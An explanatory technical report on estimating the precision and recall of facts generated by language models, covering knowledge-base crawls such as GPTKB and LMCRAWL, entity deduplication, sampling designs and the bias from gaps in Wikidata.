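# Measuring the precision and recall of facts generated by a language model without a complete ground truth

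## What precision and recall mean for a model's facts

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it, and it picks up facts in the process. If asked for Marie Curie's birthplace, such a model will usually answer Warsaw without looking anything up. Asking about many people, places and films can produce enough answers to fill a database. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) extracted 101 million statements about 2.9 million entities from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 27 hours. Some of those statements are true, some are false, and many true facts are missing.

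Precision is the share of a model's generated facts that are true, and recall is the share of a stated set of true facts that the model generated. Both measures are standard for databases and search engines, where precision is sometimes called accuracy or correctness, and recall is sometimes called completeness or coverage. Both are difficult to measure because nobody has a full list of true facts.

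### What counts as one fact

A fact is usually represented as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Alan Turing, educated at, King's College). *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a triple as an element of E × P × (E ∪ L), where E is a set of entities (identifiable things such as Marie Curie or Paris), P is a set of relations, and L is a set of literals (plain values such as dates and weights). The subject is always an entity, while the object may be an entity or a literal. A knowledge base is a finite set of triples. The largest public one is Wikidata, a volunteer-edited sister project of Wikipedia with well over a billion statements.

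Models mostly write prose, and a sentence of prose can be partly true. "Marie Curie, a native of Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1867" has the right birthplace and prize, but the date is impossible because she was born that year. Evaluators therefore split longer texts into atomic claims, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and check each claim separately. An atomic claim can include details that a bare triple has no slot for, such as the year of a prize, but either can be counted as one fact.

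### A world with ten facts

Let S be the set of facts that the model generated and T the set of true facts. Vertical bars give the number of members of a set, and S ∩ T is the set of facts that belong to both. Then:

precision = |S ∩ T| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ T| / |T|

Imagine an island with two inhabitants, two villages and exactly ten true facts.

| True fact | Does the model produce it? |
|---|---|
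| (Ana, birthplace, Eastbay) | yes |
| (Ana, occupation, baker) | yes |
| (Ana, spouse, Bo) | yes |
| (Bo, spouse, Ana) | no |
| (Bo, birthplace, Hilltop) | no |
| (Bo, occupation, fisher) | yes |
| (Bo, plays, violin) | no |
| (Eastbay, mayor, Ana) | yes |
| (Eastbay, has, harbour) | yes |
| (Hilltop, has, chapel) | no |

The model also produces two falsehoods, (Bo, birthplace, Eastbay) and (Hilltop, mayor, Bo). So S has eight members, six of them true. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%.

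Because S and T are sets, each fact should count only once. Ensuring this takes work because the same entity can appear under several names. For example, the collection of Hu and colleagues had one German river under five labels, including "River Elbe", "Elbe River" and "Elbe".

Recall equals precision × |S| / |T|, which on the island is 0.75 × 8/10 = 0.6. The same formula applies to real data whenever T is a finite list. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) treats 8,920 legal questions with known answers as T and the questions a model chose to answer as S. When SaulLM, a model with extra training on legal texts, was allowed to say "I don't know", it answered about 60% of the questions. Under the most lenient matching rule, 81.2% of those answers were right, so its recall was 0.812 × 0.602, or 48.9%. Without that option it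 answered every question, and its precision and recall were both 62.9%, so letting it decline to answer raised its precision and lowered its recall.

Reporting only one of the two numbers can therefore mislead. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) prompted 20 models to state all the facts they could about a set of entities and compared the answers with a collection of documents. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 82.7%, but its recall was 8.9%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9%, with a precision of 39.3%.

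### Taking the list away

Now suppose that nobody has the table of the island's ten facts. A checker can still go through the model's eight triples one by one, asking people in Eastbay, and find that six are true and two are false. Precision is 75%, as before, and the checker can calculate it without knowing how many other true facts there are.

The checker can estimate precision from a random sample instead of checking every fact. If a share p of n randomly sampled facts is true, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.75 and n = 1,000, this is about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±2.7 points. The margin is practically the same whether the model generated one million facts or a hundred million, so Hu and colleagues judged 1,000 of their 101 million triples.

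The formula assumes a correct verdict on every sampled fact, which is difficult to get in practice. The automatic judge used by Hu and colleagues could rate 61% of the sampled triples only as "plausible". A sampling error of two or three points is a small problem by comparison.

Recall has a more fundamental measurement problem. Suppose the island has 600 true facts instead of ten. The model still outputs the same eight triples, six of them true, so precision stays at 75%, but recall drops from 60% to 1%. Even a perfect check of the whole output couldn't reveal the difference, because the output is identical in both cases. Checking the output gives |S| and an estimate of |S ∩ T|, but it can't give |T|, which depends only on the island.

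*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) extracted facts from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, without a complete set of facts to measure recall against. It reported the number of verified facts and described this as "recall without the denominator". Such a count, or yield, can be very useful, but it is not a proportion.

For some relations, the denominator of recall is ill-defined as well as unknown, because T has no clear boundary. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. Playing the violin is surely one, but it is unclear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate counts. They therefore define recall only for a part of the world with clear boundaries, such as the member states of the United Nations or the awards of one person. If Marie Curie received 37 awards, a knowledge base that lists two of them has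 a recall of 2/37, about 5.4%, for that selection. Their formula divides the number of recorded facts by the number of true ones, because they assume for simplicity that everything in the knowledge base is correct. We can't assume this of a language model, so the numerator uses the intersection S ∩ T.

### What absence from a database means

The tempting substitute for T is an existing database. Whether this works depends on how one reads the gaps.

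Under the closed-world reading, a fact that is absent from the database is false. This suits a company's staff register, where anyone not listed does not work there. Under the open-world reading, an absent fact may be true or false. For example, if a small database lists only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie, the closed-world reading implies that she was not an Australian citizen, which is correct, and that she was not a French citizen, which is wrong. The open-world reading gives "unknown" in both cases. This avoids the mistake about France, but it also means that a database of positive facts can never justify answering "no" to any question.

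In the island example, suppose a reference database holds five of the ten true facts: Ana's birthplace, her marriage to Bo, Bo's birthplace, Bo's occupation and the mayor of Eastbay. It contains four of the model's eight triples. Under the closed-world reading, the other four count as false, so estimated precision is 4/8, or 50%, when the true value is 75%. Estimated recall against the database is 4/5, or 80%, when the true value is 60%. Under the open-world reading, the other four triples may be true or false, so precision could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

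One compromise, the partial completeness assumption, treats the database as complete for a subject and relation once it lists at least one object for them. The island's database lists Hilltop as Bo's birthplace, so the model's claim that he was born in Eastbay is correctly marked false, since people have only one birthplace. The assumption is riskier for relations with many objects. If a database listed Curie's physics prize and her Franklin Medal but omitted her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a correct claim that she won the chemistry prize would be marked false.

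How much this matters depends on the size of the gaps, which are very large in general-purpose databases. Razniewski and colleagues list several causes, including incomplete sources, documents that are offline or hard to reach, extraction software that misses facts in the texts it processes, and human editors' limited time. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) examined the entries of 6.5 million people as of 6 August 2026 and found that about 64% had no birthplace statement. Everybody has a birthplace, so about 4.2 million true facts are missing from this one relation. Under the closed-world reading, a model that correctly supplies one of them is marked wrong.

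The gaps are also uneven. In the same data, 38% of people had a recorded citizenship and about 1% a recorded ethnicity. Western Europe and North America accounted for roughly 53% of the citizenship statements, compared with 14% of the world's population (a rough comparison, since Wikidata also covers the dead). In *Filling in the Blanks?*, Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025) review 45 papers on such gaps and attribute part of the pattern to the volunteers, most of whom keep to the subjects that interest them. Many items also have very little data.

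Because of this unevenness, the closed-world error can't be removed by subtracting a constant. Two equally truthful models will get different scores if one generates facts mostly about well-covered subjects and the other does not. Models' outputs do include entities outside Wikidata. In samples from the collection of Hu and colleagues, web search confirmed the existence of 74% of the entities, but only 37% were in Wikidata. At least 37% of the entities were therefore confirmed by web search but missing from Wikidata.

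### All true facts, or all stored facts

T is a set of facts about the world. Recall can also be measured against the facts that the model has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose that the island's model has stored eight of the ten true facts and produced six of those. Its recall is 6/10, or 60%, of the world's facts and 6/8, or 75%, of the true facts it has stored. If none of the six was a lucky guess, multiplying the share of true facts stored by the share of those produced gives the recall of the world's facts: 8/10 × 6/8 = 6/10.

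A low recall of the world's facts can mean that the model never learned them, or that it learned them but the prompt failed to bring them out. The title of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) refers to this contrast. Some papers also use "recall" for retrieving a stored fact, but "access" is less confusing. A result from Giordano and Razniewski shows how large the gap between storage and access can be. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% with the same weights. Some of the gain may be guesswork, since precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%, but missing storage can hardly explain why recall was so low at low effort.

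People who build databases want recall to measure the share of the world's facts they get from the model. They use the model as a cheap source, and each false triple adds an error to the database. Hu and colleagues put their API cost at $0.0001 per correct triple, compared with earlier estimates of $0.01 to $0.15 for automated construction and $2 to $6 for manual work. Any further facts stored in the model matter to a builder only if a better prompt could extract them.

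People who audit models study the stored facts themselves. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) analysed 100 million triples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and found, for instance, that they covered about 1.2 million persons. When the team asked ChatGPT directly, it replied that it did not "know" any individual persons. Fixed question lists are little help here because, as *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) argues, they test only what the experimenters thought of beforehand. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) argues more generally for writing out a model's stored facts in readable form. Recall in the second sense is a natural worry for such a project, and *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) raises the question of whether the method of Hu and colleagues captures the essence of what a model has stored. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) may serve both groups, since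 it offers its 38.4 million triples as a usable knowledge base and as a way to inspect the model.

Auditors also want to find the model's false statements, which the recall formula does not cover. This is one reason several of these papers use the phrase "knowledge (or beliefs)". In everyday use and in most philosophy, knowing something requires that it be true, and some accounts also require justification or consistency with whatever else one holds. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) works out what such definitions would require of a language model. Cohen and colleagues use a simple rule that counts whatever the model states as a belief and its true beliefs as knowledge. In the notation of the island example, S is then the set of the model's beliefs, S ∩ T is its knowledge, and precision is the share of its beliefs that are knowledge.

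Hu and colleagues kept the customary term "knowledge base" but thought "belief base" equally apt, because some of their triples are false or inconsistent. The inconsistency is plainest for marriage. The island's model produced Ana's marriage to Bo but not Bo's marriage to Ana. Similarly, only 8,000 of GPT-4o-mini's 318,000 spouse triples had a counterpart in the other direction.

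## Getting facts out of the model and counting them

The set S of generated facts depends on the elicitation, which consists of the prompts, the sampling settings and the stopping rule. Changing any of these can change the precision and yield of the same model.

### Question sets and crawls

The simplest way to get facts out of a model is to ask it a fixed list of questions. LAMA, a benchmark from 2019, has about 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements, and Head-to-Tail, from 2024, has about 18,000 questions. Every model gets the same items and each item has a known answer, so recall of the listed answers is easy to calculate.

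Such lists suffer from availability bias. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the idea of availability to describe people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Similarly, a question set for a language model finds only the facts its author thought to ask about. An author who takes the questions from Wikidata, for instance, will miss every relation that Wikidata lacks. When Hu and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini choose the relations, the output included 342,000 triples about historical significance, 84,000 about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies, three relations with no equivalent in Wikidata. In the output of GPT-4.1, Ghosh and colleagues found 37,338 logo triples whose objects were image file names, which a benchmark author is unlikely to ask for.

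A crawl avoids much of this bias. It starts from one entity, prompts the model for facts about it, and then does the same for each new entity named in the answers. But different models end up answering questions about different subjects. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedia articles, starting from the same subject and following the links in each article. Among the first 120,000 or so articles from each model, only 20,417 subjects appeared in all three collections, about 17% of each collection and 7.3% of all distinct subjects. If one of these models scores higher on precision, it may be more accurate, or it may have written about easier subjects.

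The benchmark of Giordano and Razniewski is a compromise that fixes the entities but leaves open which facts the model generates about them. The choice of entities still has some availability bias, because each one needs a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements.

### Asking about one relation at a time

Cohen and colleagues called their crawl LMCRAWL. It relies on few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains several solved examples and the model continues the pattern. For each entity, the crawl works as follows:

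1. The model lists other names for the entity by completing the phrase "is also known as" three times.
2. For each name, the model lists relevant relations. The prompt shows seven Wikidata entities with their relations. For the Philippines, the answer might include "capital" and "calling code".
3. Three further prompts rephrase each relation, so that "occupation" might also become "profession".
4. The model gives the objects for each combination of name and relation, such as Barack Obama and "child". There may be several objects, or the answer may be "Don't know". The crawl keeps an object only if at least two phrasings of the relation produce it.
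5. The objects become the subjects of the next round.

The "Don't know" option needs examples of questions the model can't answer. The team found them by running step 4 without the option and looking for answers that disagreed with Wikidata. If the model gave a wrong birthplace for the footballer Ferydoon Zandi, the prompt would show that question with "Don't know" as the answer. Five of the ten examples in the final prompt had "Don't know" as the answer, and the other five had correct answers.

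The team tested the parts of the method on 20 validation entities, with one round of expansion. Greedy decoding takes the most probable continuation at each step, while the sampling version pools three randomised answers.

| Version | Precision | Verified facts per entity |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 64.9% | 22.2 |
| Greedy | 77.5% | 12.5 |
| Sampling with "Don't know" | 71.4% | 17.7 |
| Greedy with "Don't know" | 82.9% | 10.2 |
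| Greedy with "Don't know" and relation paraphrases | 80.9% | 12.7 |
| Greedy with "Don't know" and subject paraphrases | 80.6% | 12.2 |
| Full method | 88.3% | 13.0 |

Dividing the number of verified facts by the precision gives a rough estimate of the total output. By this estimate, the greedy version produced about 16.1 triples per entity, 3.6 of them false. Adding the "Don't know" option cut this to 12.3 triples, 2.1 of them false. The option therefore removed about 1.5 false facts per entity but also 2.3 true ones, which is worthwhile only if a false fact does more harm than a missing one. The full method recovered the lost yield and had about 1.7 false facts per entity.

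It is unclear why using both kinds of paraphrase raised precision when using either alone lowered it slightly. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were only 20 entities and the standard deviation of precision between them was about 17 points for the greedy version and 8 for the full method. The full method also lost its advantage in yield after a second round of expansion, with 69.8 verified facts per starting entity compared with 87.8 for the greedy version. But precision matters more in a second round, because a false object can become the subject of further false facts.

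### Asking for everything at once

LMCRAWL needs several calls for every relation of every entity, which would be far too slow for millions of entities. GPTKB, the method of Hu and colleagues, asks for all of an entity's triples in one prompt. Its crawl began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and proceeded breadth-first, finishing all entities one link away from Bush before moving on to those two links away. The entities at each distance form a layer.

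After each answer, the crawl must select the objects that merit their own prompts, such as "MIT" but not "1094 km". Early attempts drifted into translations and other facts about words. Standard software for recognising named entities is designed for whole sentences and handled bare labels poorly, so GPT-4o-mini did the selection too. The crawl sent prompts about 5.8 million entities and got a non-empty answer for 2.9 million.

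The output had 788,000 different relation names, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf", so a clustering program merged similar ones afterwards. It compared the names' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The program went from the most to the least frequent name and merged each into the most similar of the more frequent names if the similarity passed a threshold. The threshold was lower for rare names, so the program merged those more readily. This left 567,000 relations.

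The program removed duplicate entities only for humans. It compared people with the same birth date and merged two if their names were similar enough and 30% of their triples were identical. It did not merge duplicate rivers, so the Elbe still appeared under five names.

*GPTKB v1.5* repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1, a larger model. GPTKB 2.0 used GPT-5.1 and a different way of handling entities.

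| Crawl | Model | Entities | Triples | Relations after merging | API cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 101 million | 567,000 | $3,500 | 27 hours |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million | 381,000 | $14,136 | 18 days |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 38.4 million | 208,000 | $6,992 | 70 days |

These sizes are weak evidence of how much each model has stored. The first two crawls stopped after ten layers with entities still in the queue, and the third had queried the model about only about a million of its 1.6 million entities. Its published average of 38.4 triples per entity appears to use that million as the denominator. Dividing by all 1.6 million gives 24.

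The prompt also affects how many triples the model returns. Without guidance, GPT-4o-mini returned similar numbers of triples for famous and obscure subjects, so the prompt suggests larger numbers for popular ones. In the resulting data, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50. These round numbers probably reflect the instruction more than the amount of stored knowledge.

A single answer is also incomplete. The team repeated the Vannevar Bush prompt 100 times, and most answers fell into two groups, one averaging 21 triples and the other 38. The 52 answers in the first group contained 79 different triples in total, although some were paraphrases of others.

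### Telling entities apart during the crawl

Cleanup after the crawl can merge two names for one entity, but separating two entities that share a name is much harder. If the crawl treats "Munich" as a single entity, it will query the model about Munich once and may never query it about the 2005 film. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) therefore does this work during the crawl. In GPTKB 2.0, each entity has an identifier, a label, a one-sentence description and a list of other names. The prompt includes the description to specify which Munich the question is about.

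Suppose the crawl produces the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich). The program retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar labels, and GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, compares them with the triple. If the only Munich so far is the Bavarian capital, the right answer is "none of the above". GPT-5.1 then writes a description of the film Munich, and a second comparison checks that description against existing entities with exactly the same label. The second comparison matters for labels such as "Faculty of Law", which 309 entities in the collection share. When the team left it out, 22% of the sampled merges involved an entity that already had a duplicate.

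Running many comparisons in parallel can also count a new entity twice, because two mentions of it may arrive together before either is in the collection. The program therefore groups similar labels and processes only the earliest mention in each group, unless the label has already come up more than 50 times.

Without disambiguation, the crawl would have had 2,316,275 entities, one for each label. Disambiguation reduced the count by 31%, to 1,592,185. The program split 41,275 labels among 131,990 entities, which raised the count by about 91,000, so merging must have lowered it by roughly 815,000.

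The effect on a single question can be much larger. Counting by label gave 365 members of the eurozone, and GPTKB 2.0 gave 30. The true number is 21, and the excess in GPTKB 2.0 comes partly from treating countries and their governments as separate entities. In hand-checked samples of 100, the program was right in 98 merges of entities with identical labels and 91 merges of entities with different labels. All 100 pairs that it had kept apart despite a shared label were different entities. Searches for leftover duplicates found none for 95 of 100 entities, though they could have missed duplicates with very different names.

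### How counting changes the result

Duplicates can inflate both precision and apparent recall, as the island from the previous section shows. The model produced eight triples, six of them true, out of ten true facts. Suppose it also repeats Ana's birthplace, occupation and marriage under the name "Ana the baker". A program that compares strings now counts eleven triples, nine of them true. Precision rises from 75% to 82%, and apparent recall from 60% to 90%. Adding a paraphrased relation, (Ana, profession, baker), brings apparent recall to 100%, although four of the island's facts are still missing.

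Real crawls probably have the same bias because popular entities tend to have more names. For example, the United States has 128 names in GPTKB 2.0. If a model is also more accurate about popular entities, their duplicates will raise precision.

*LLMpedia* shows how much repetition a crawl can contain. The roughly one million articles by GPT-5 mini had 70.2 million links, which the pipeline reduced to 12.5 million candidate subjects. Merging names that differed only in capitals or punctuation, such as "U.S." and "US", left 2.3 million. Filtering out general terms such as "engineer" reduced these to 1.65 million, and a search for similar names reduced them to 1.12 million. Most of the early reduction was harmless because many articles mention the same common entities.

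Merging too much can also cause errors by turning true facts into false ones. Two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga lived about a century apart. The first was the mother of Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino, and the second became Holy Roman Empress. GPT-5.1 generated a triple about Eleonora Gonzaga's influence on Guidobaldo, but the program attached it to the empress, who lived too late to influence him. Crude rules carry similar risks. LMCRAWL removed a fact if its words overlapped too much with those of another fact. If this comparison ignores word order, as such measures usually do, it treats (Ana, spouse, Bo) and (Bo, spouse, Ana) as identical, and LMCRAWL deletes one of them.

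Relation names can also hide part of a fact. For example, GPT-5.1 produced (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km), which puts Dresden in the relation name. Creating a new relation for each destination inflates the number of relations without adding a new kind of knowledge, but merging them all into "distance" would lose the destination.

Vague objects cause a different problem. GPT-4o-mini gave the wildlife of the Elbe as "various fish species" in one triple and "fish species" in another. Even after these are merged, the remaining triple is barely informative and almost impossible to get wrong, yet it counts as much as an exact birth date. GPT-5.1 produced (Victoria Street railway station, distanceFrom, Maitland railway station), which gives no distance. A crawl that counts such triples can have high yield and high precision while containing little of use. One remedy is to decide before counting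 how specific an object must be, and to report the yield with and without that rule.

### Whether a crawl ends and whether it repeats

None of the large crawls ran until there was nothing left to ask. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* therefore studied small ones, called miniGPTKBs, restricted to ancient Babylon, the television series The Big Bang Theory, or the DAX 40 index of German companies. It crawled each topic ten times with GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, and all 30 crawls ended by themselves. The Babylon crawls took about three hours and produced 1,670 entities on average, compared with 163 for The Big Bang Theory and 274 for the DAX 40.

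Other models behaved very differently on the Babylon topic. The study stopped crawls that were still going after 96 hours.

| Model | Crawls that ended | Average entities | Average triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 11,671 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 | 4,131 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
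| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 16,550 |

Llama 4 Scout's yield was over 200 times that of GPT-4.1-mini, but much of it was junk. Its entities included invented Wikidata identifiers and the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken repeated "mu" at the end of a king's name, and each extra syllable counted as a new entity. Its malformed answers also kept interrupting the crawl. Ranking these models by yield alone would put them in nearly the wrong order. Warning signs include many variants of one name and numbered series, such as GPT-4o-mini's "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

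The study then compared the entities found by repeated crawls. It used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of entities found by both crawls by the number found by at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one crawl finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, they share one name out of four, so J = 0.25. The mean for Babylon was 0.33. For two crawls of equal size, this means that about half of one crawl's entities reappear in the other, because the shared proportion is 2J/(1 + J). Some of the remaining differences are only in wording, like the two names for the temple. When the study also accepted names with nearly identical embeddings, 58% of entities had a match.

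The overlap was higher for the other topics, at 0.41 for the television series and 0.51 for the share index. It was also higher for popular entities than for those missing from Wikidata.

The number of entities found varied much less between runs than the entities themselves. For Babylon, the standard deviation of the count was only 12% of the mean. A stable count is therefore weak evidence that a crawl has found everything. Later in the report, we use the overlap between runs to estimate how much is still missing.

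Small differences early in a crawl can have large effects. The study examined 20 entities that the first Babylon crawl found and the second did not. The most common reason was that the second crawl had never reached the entity that led to them. Five of the 20 were in the second crawl under a slightly different spelling.

The study also varied the setting:

- Ten different starting entities, from famous kings to minor gods, made almost no difference. The crawls averaged 1,683 entities, with an overlap of 0.33.
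- Raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, from 0 to 1 also changed little. The average was 1,706 entities and the overlap 0.32. Even at temperature 0, repeated crawls differed.
- Language mattered a great deal. The yield ranged from 412 entities in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian, and the Italian, German and French crawls did not end. After translation into English, the overlap between languages was 0.06, though errors in the translation lowered it further.
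- Changing the model gave an overlap of 0.27.

Keeping only what several crawls agree on gives a steadier result. Intersecting three Babylon crawls left between 564 and 689 entities, and the share with a close match in another such intersection rose from 58% to 75%. This discarded more than half of the yield, probably including many correct but obscure entities. The study did not check accuracy, and agreement doesn't prove it, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

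### Choosing which facts to check

After removing duplicates, the evaluator has to draw a sample to check. The most direct way is to give each triple the same chance of being picked. This estimates the share of all triples that are true, but gives entities with many triples more influence. Giordano and Razniewski instead drew an entity at random and then one of its triples, so every entity counts equally.

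The two methods measure different things. Suppose a crawl has 100 popular entities with 50 triples each, 90% of them true, and 900 obscure ones with 10 triples each, 60% of them true. Of the 14,000 triples, 9,900 are true, so sampling triples gives a precision of about 71%. Sampling entities first gives 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60%, or 63%. A database builder will usually want the first number, while someone studying how the model handles a typical entity will want the second.

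Either sample may contain too few facts from some part of the crawl to judge that part separately. The usual solution is to divide the collection into strata, such as crawl layers, and sample from each. Saeed and Razniewski took 200 articles from each of the layers 2 to 6. Among subjects that Wikipedia covers, the true rate (the share of all checked claims found true) fell from 84.6% in layer 2 to 56.0% in layer 6. The plain average of the five layers, which gives small early layers as much weight as large late ones, is 72.5%, but a uniform random sample from the whole collection gave 68.4%.

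To estimate the overall precision from strata, each one must have a weight equal to its share of all triples. If stratum h has weight W_h, sample size n_h and sampled precision p_h, then:

precision = Σ W_h p_h

standard error = √(Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h)

As an example, take a crawl checked with 300 facts from each of three strata.

| Layers | Share of all triples | Sampled precision |
|---|---|---|
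| 1–4 | 5% | 90% |
| 5–7 | 25% | 80% |
| 8–10 | 70% | 60% |

The weighted precision is 66.5%, with a standard error of about 2.1 points, compared with a plain average of 76.7%. A simple random sample of 900 triples would have had a standard error of 1.6 points, so sampling the strata equally makes the overall estimate slightly worse but gives a usable estimate for each stratum. Dividing the 900 checks in proportion to the weights would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points, but only 45 of the checked facts would come from the first four layers.

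Layers are convenient because the crawl records them automatically, but they depend on the starting entity. Popularity is often more meaningful. Cohen and colleagues measured an entity's popularity by its number of facts in Wikidata. In each of 25 categories, they drew two starting entities from the full list and two from the top 1,000, so their unweighted average gives popular entities far more influence than a random draw would.

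A Wikidata count also needs a separate stratum for entities that Wikidata lacks. The number of times an entity appears in the crawl itself is an alternative that covers every entity. In GPTKB 2.0, 55.6% of the entities appear only once and 83.6% fewer than five times. These entities are the long tail, about which there is little text, and a sample of famous names would miss almost all of them.

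## Scoring facts against a database with gaps

After drawing a sample, the evaluator has to find out which facts are true. The easiest way is to look them up in a reference database such as Wikidata. A program can do this for millions of facts and get the same result each time. But gaps in the database can distort the scores so much that a less accurate model ranks above a more accurate one.

### From a generated triple to a label

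Suppose a model generates the triple (Marie Curie, born in, "Warsaw, Poland"). The lookup has four steps:

1. Link the entity. The program searches for Marie Curie's Wikidata item, usually by comparing the generated name with each item's label and alternative names.
2. Align the relation. "Born in" has to become Wikidata's "place of birth".
3. Match the object. The program decides whether "Warsaw, Poland" means the same as Wikidata's "Warsaw".
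4. Label the triple. A match counts as true. A triple without a match is false under the closed-world reading and undecided under the open-world reading.

A true fact can fail at any of the first three steps. *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)* (2023) reports that many Wikidata items lack alternative names, which made it harder for a program to find the right item. Other items have very long or faulty labels, according to *Survey on English Entity Linking on Wikidata* (2021). Hu and colleagues note that GPTKB's relation names do not exactly match Wikidata's and that GPTKB's objects are much wordier. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023), the model sometimes produced "French" where Wikidata had "France". A hand-made dictionary can fix this, but each relation needs its own.

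A false claim can also be scored as correct, either because it matches a true fact about someone with the same name or because the database contains the same mistake.

### How gaps change the score

Let p be the true precision and c the share of the true generated facts that are in the database. Let m be the share of those that the program manages to match, and f the share of false facts that it matches by mistake. Then p·c·m of all the generated facts are true and matched, while (1 − p)·f are false and matched. Under the closed-world reading, this gives:

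measured precision = p·c·m + (1 − p)·f

Suppose Systems A and B both have m = 0.9 and f = 0.01, but A writes about many obscure subjects while B keeps to well-documented ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True precision (p) | 80% | 70% |
| True facts present in the database (c) | 40% | 80% |
| True and matched | 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.288 | 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| False but matched | 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003 |
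| Measured precision | 29% | 51% |

System B scores 22 points higher although it is less accurate. System A would match its score only if the database contained about 70% of System A's true facts. A larger sample doesn't help, because it reduces sampling error but not the bias caused by gaps in the database.

In principle, the evaluator can solve the formula for the true precision:

p = (measured precision − f) / (c·m − f)

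For System A this gives the correct 80% if c is known to be 40%. A guess of 50% gives 64%, and a guess of 35% gives 92%. To estimate c well, the evaluator needs a sample of the model's true facts, but getting one requires judging facts by some other means, which would reveal the precision directly. Using a value of c from another model or subject area is unsafe because the facts in a database are most likely not a random sample of the true ones, as Schouterden, Bekker and colleagues (2022) argue in *Unifying Knowledge Base Completion with PU Learning to Mitigate the Observation Bias*.

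A more practical check is to judge 50 or 100 unmatched facts by hand. In the example, 72% of System A's unmatched facts are true, compared with 40% of System B's. If many unmatched facts are true, the score reflects the database's coverage more than the model's errors.

### How much of GPTKB is in Wikidata

Hu and colleagues looked up a random sample of 2,000 GPTKB subjects in Wikidata. They found an item with exactly the same label for 24% and one with a similar label for another 6.5%. The remaining 69.5% had no match. The 37% mentioned earlier is from the same paper but is a weighted average over the layers of the crawl.

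Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between 30.5% and 37%, since the standard error for a sample of 2,000 is only about one point. The weighting could matter, because coverage falls steeply with distance from the starting entity. About 78% of the entities in the first five layers were in Wikidata, compared with just over 20% in layer 10. The first five layers have only about 20,000 entities, so the average depends almost entirely on the samples and weights for the later layers. The two lookups may also have used different matching rules. A more tolerant search finds more true matches, but it also accepts more wrong ones. Even an exact label match can be wrong, for example when "Munich" in the model's output refers to the film but is matched to the city.

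Either figure severely limits what a closed-world score can show. If all subjects had the same number of triples, GPTKB could score at most about 37%, even if every triple were true.

Even when Wikidata includes the subject, a triple missing from it may be true or false. GPTKB had 41 triples about Vannevar Bush, the crawl's starting entity, and more than ten were absent from Wikidata. They included his affiliation with the US government, which is correct, and his number of children, which was off by one. Under the closed-world reading, both count as false.

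### Scoring only covered subjects

The simplest fix is to drop every fact whose subject is not in the database. This raises c, often by a lot, but not to 100%. For example, *Wikidata as a seed for Web Extraction* (2024) counted 223,281 Wikidata items with a link to MusicBrainz, an online music encyclopedia, and 65,074 of them (29%) had no value for sex or gender. Some of these items may be bands, which have no sex or gender, and a program can't tell them from real gaps.

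Dropping subjects that the database lacks also changes what the score measures. Suppose 37% of a crawl's facts are about covered subjects and 85% of those are true, while only 60% of the others are true. The precision of the whole crawl is 69%, but even a perfect check of the covered facts gives 85%. That score is valid for the covered facts and should be labeled "precision on subjects in Wikidata".

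Many benchmarks have had this restriction from the start. Veseli and colleagues list several, including FB15k, whose 15,000 entities each had at least 100 statements in 2013, and LAMA, whose subjects all have a Wikipedia page.

When comparing two models, scoring only the subjects that both wrote about removes one reason for c to differ. It may still differ if one model writes more about well-covered relations such as birthplace and the other writes more about hobbies.

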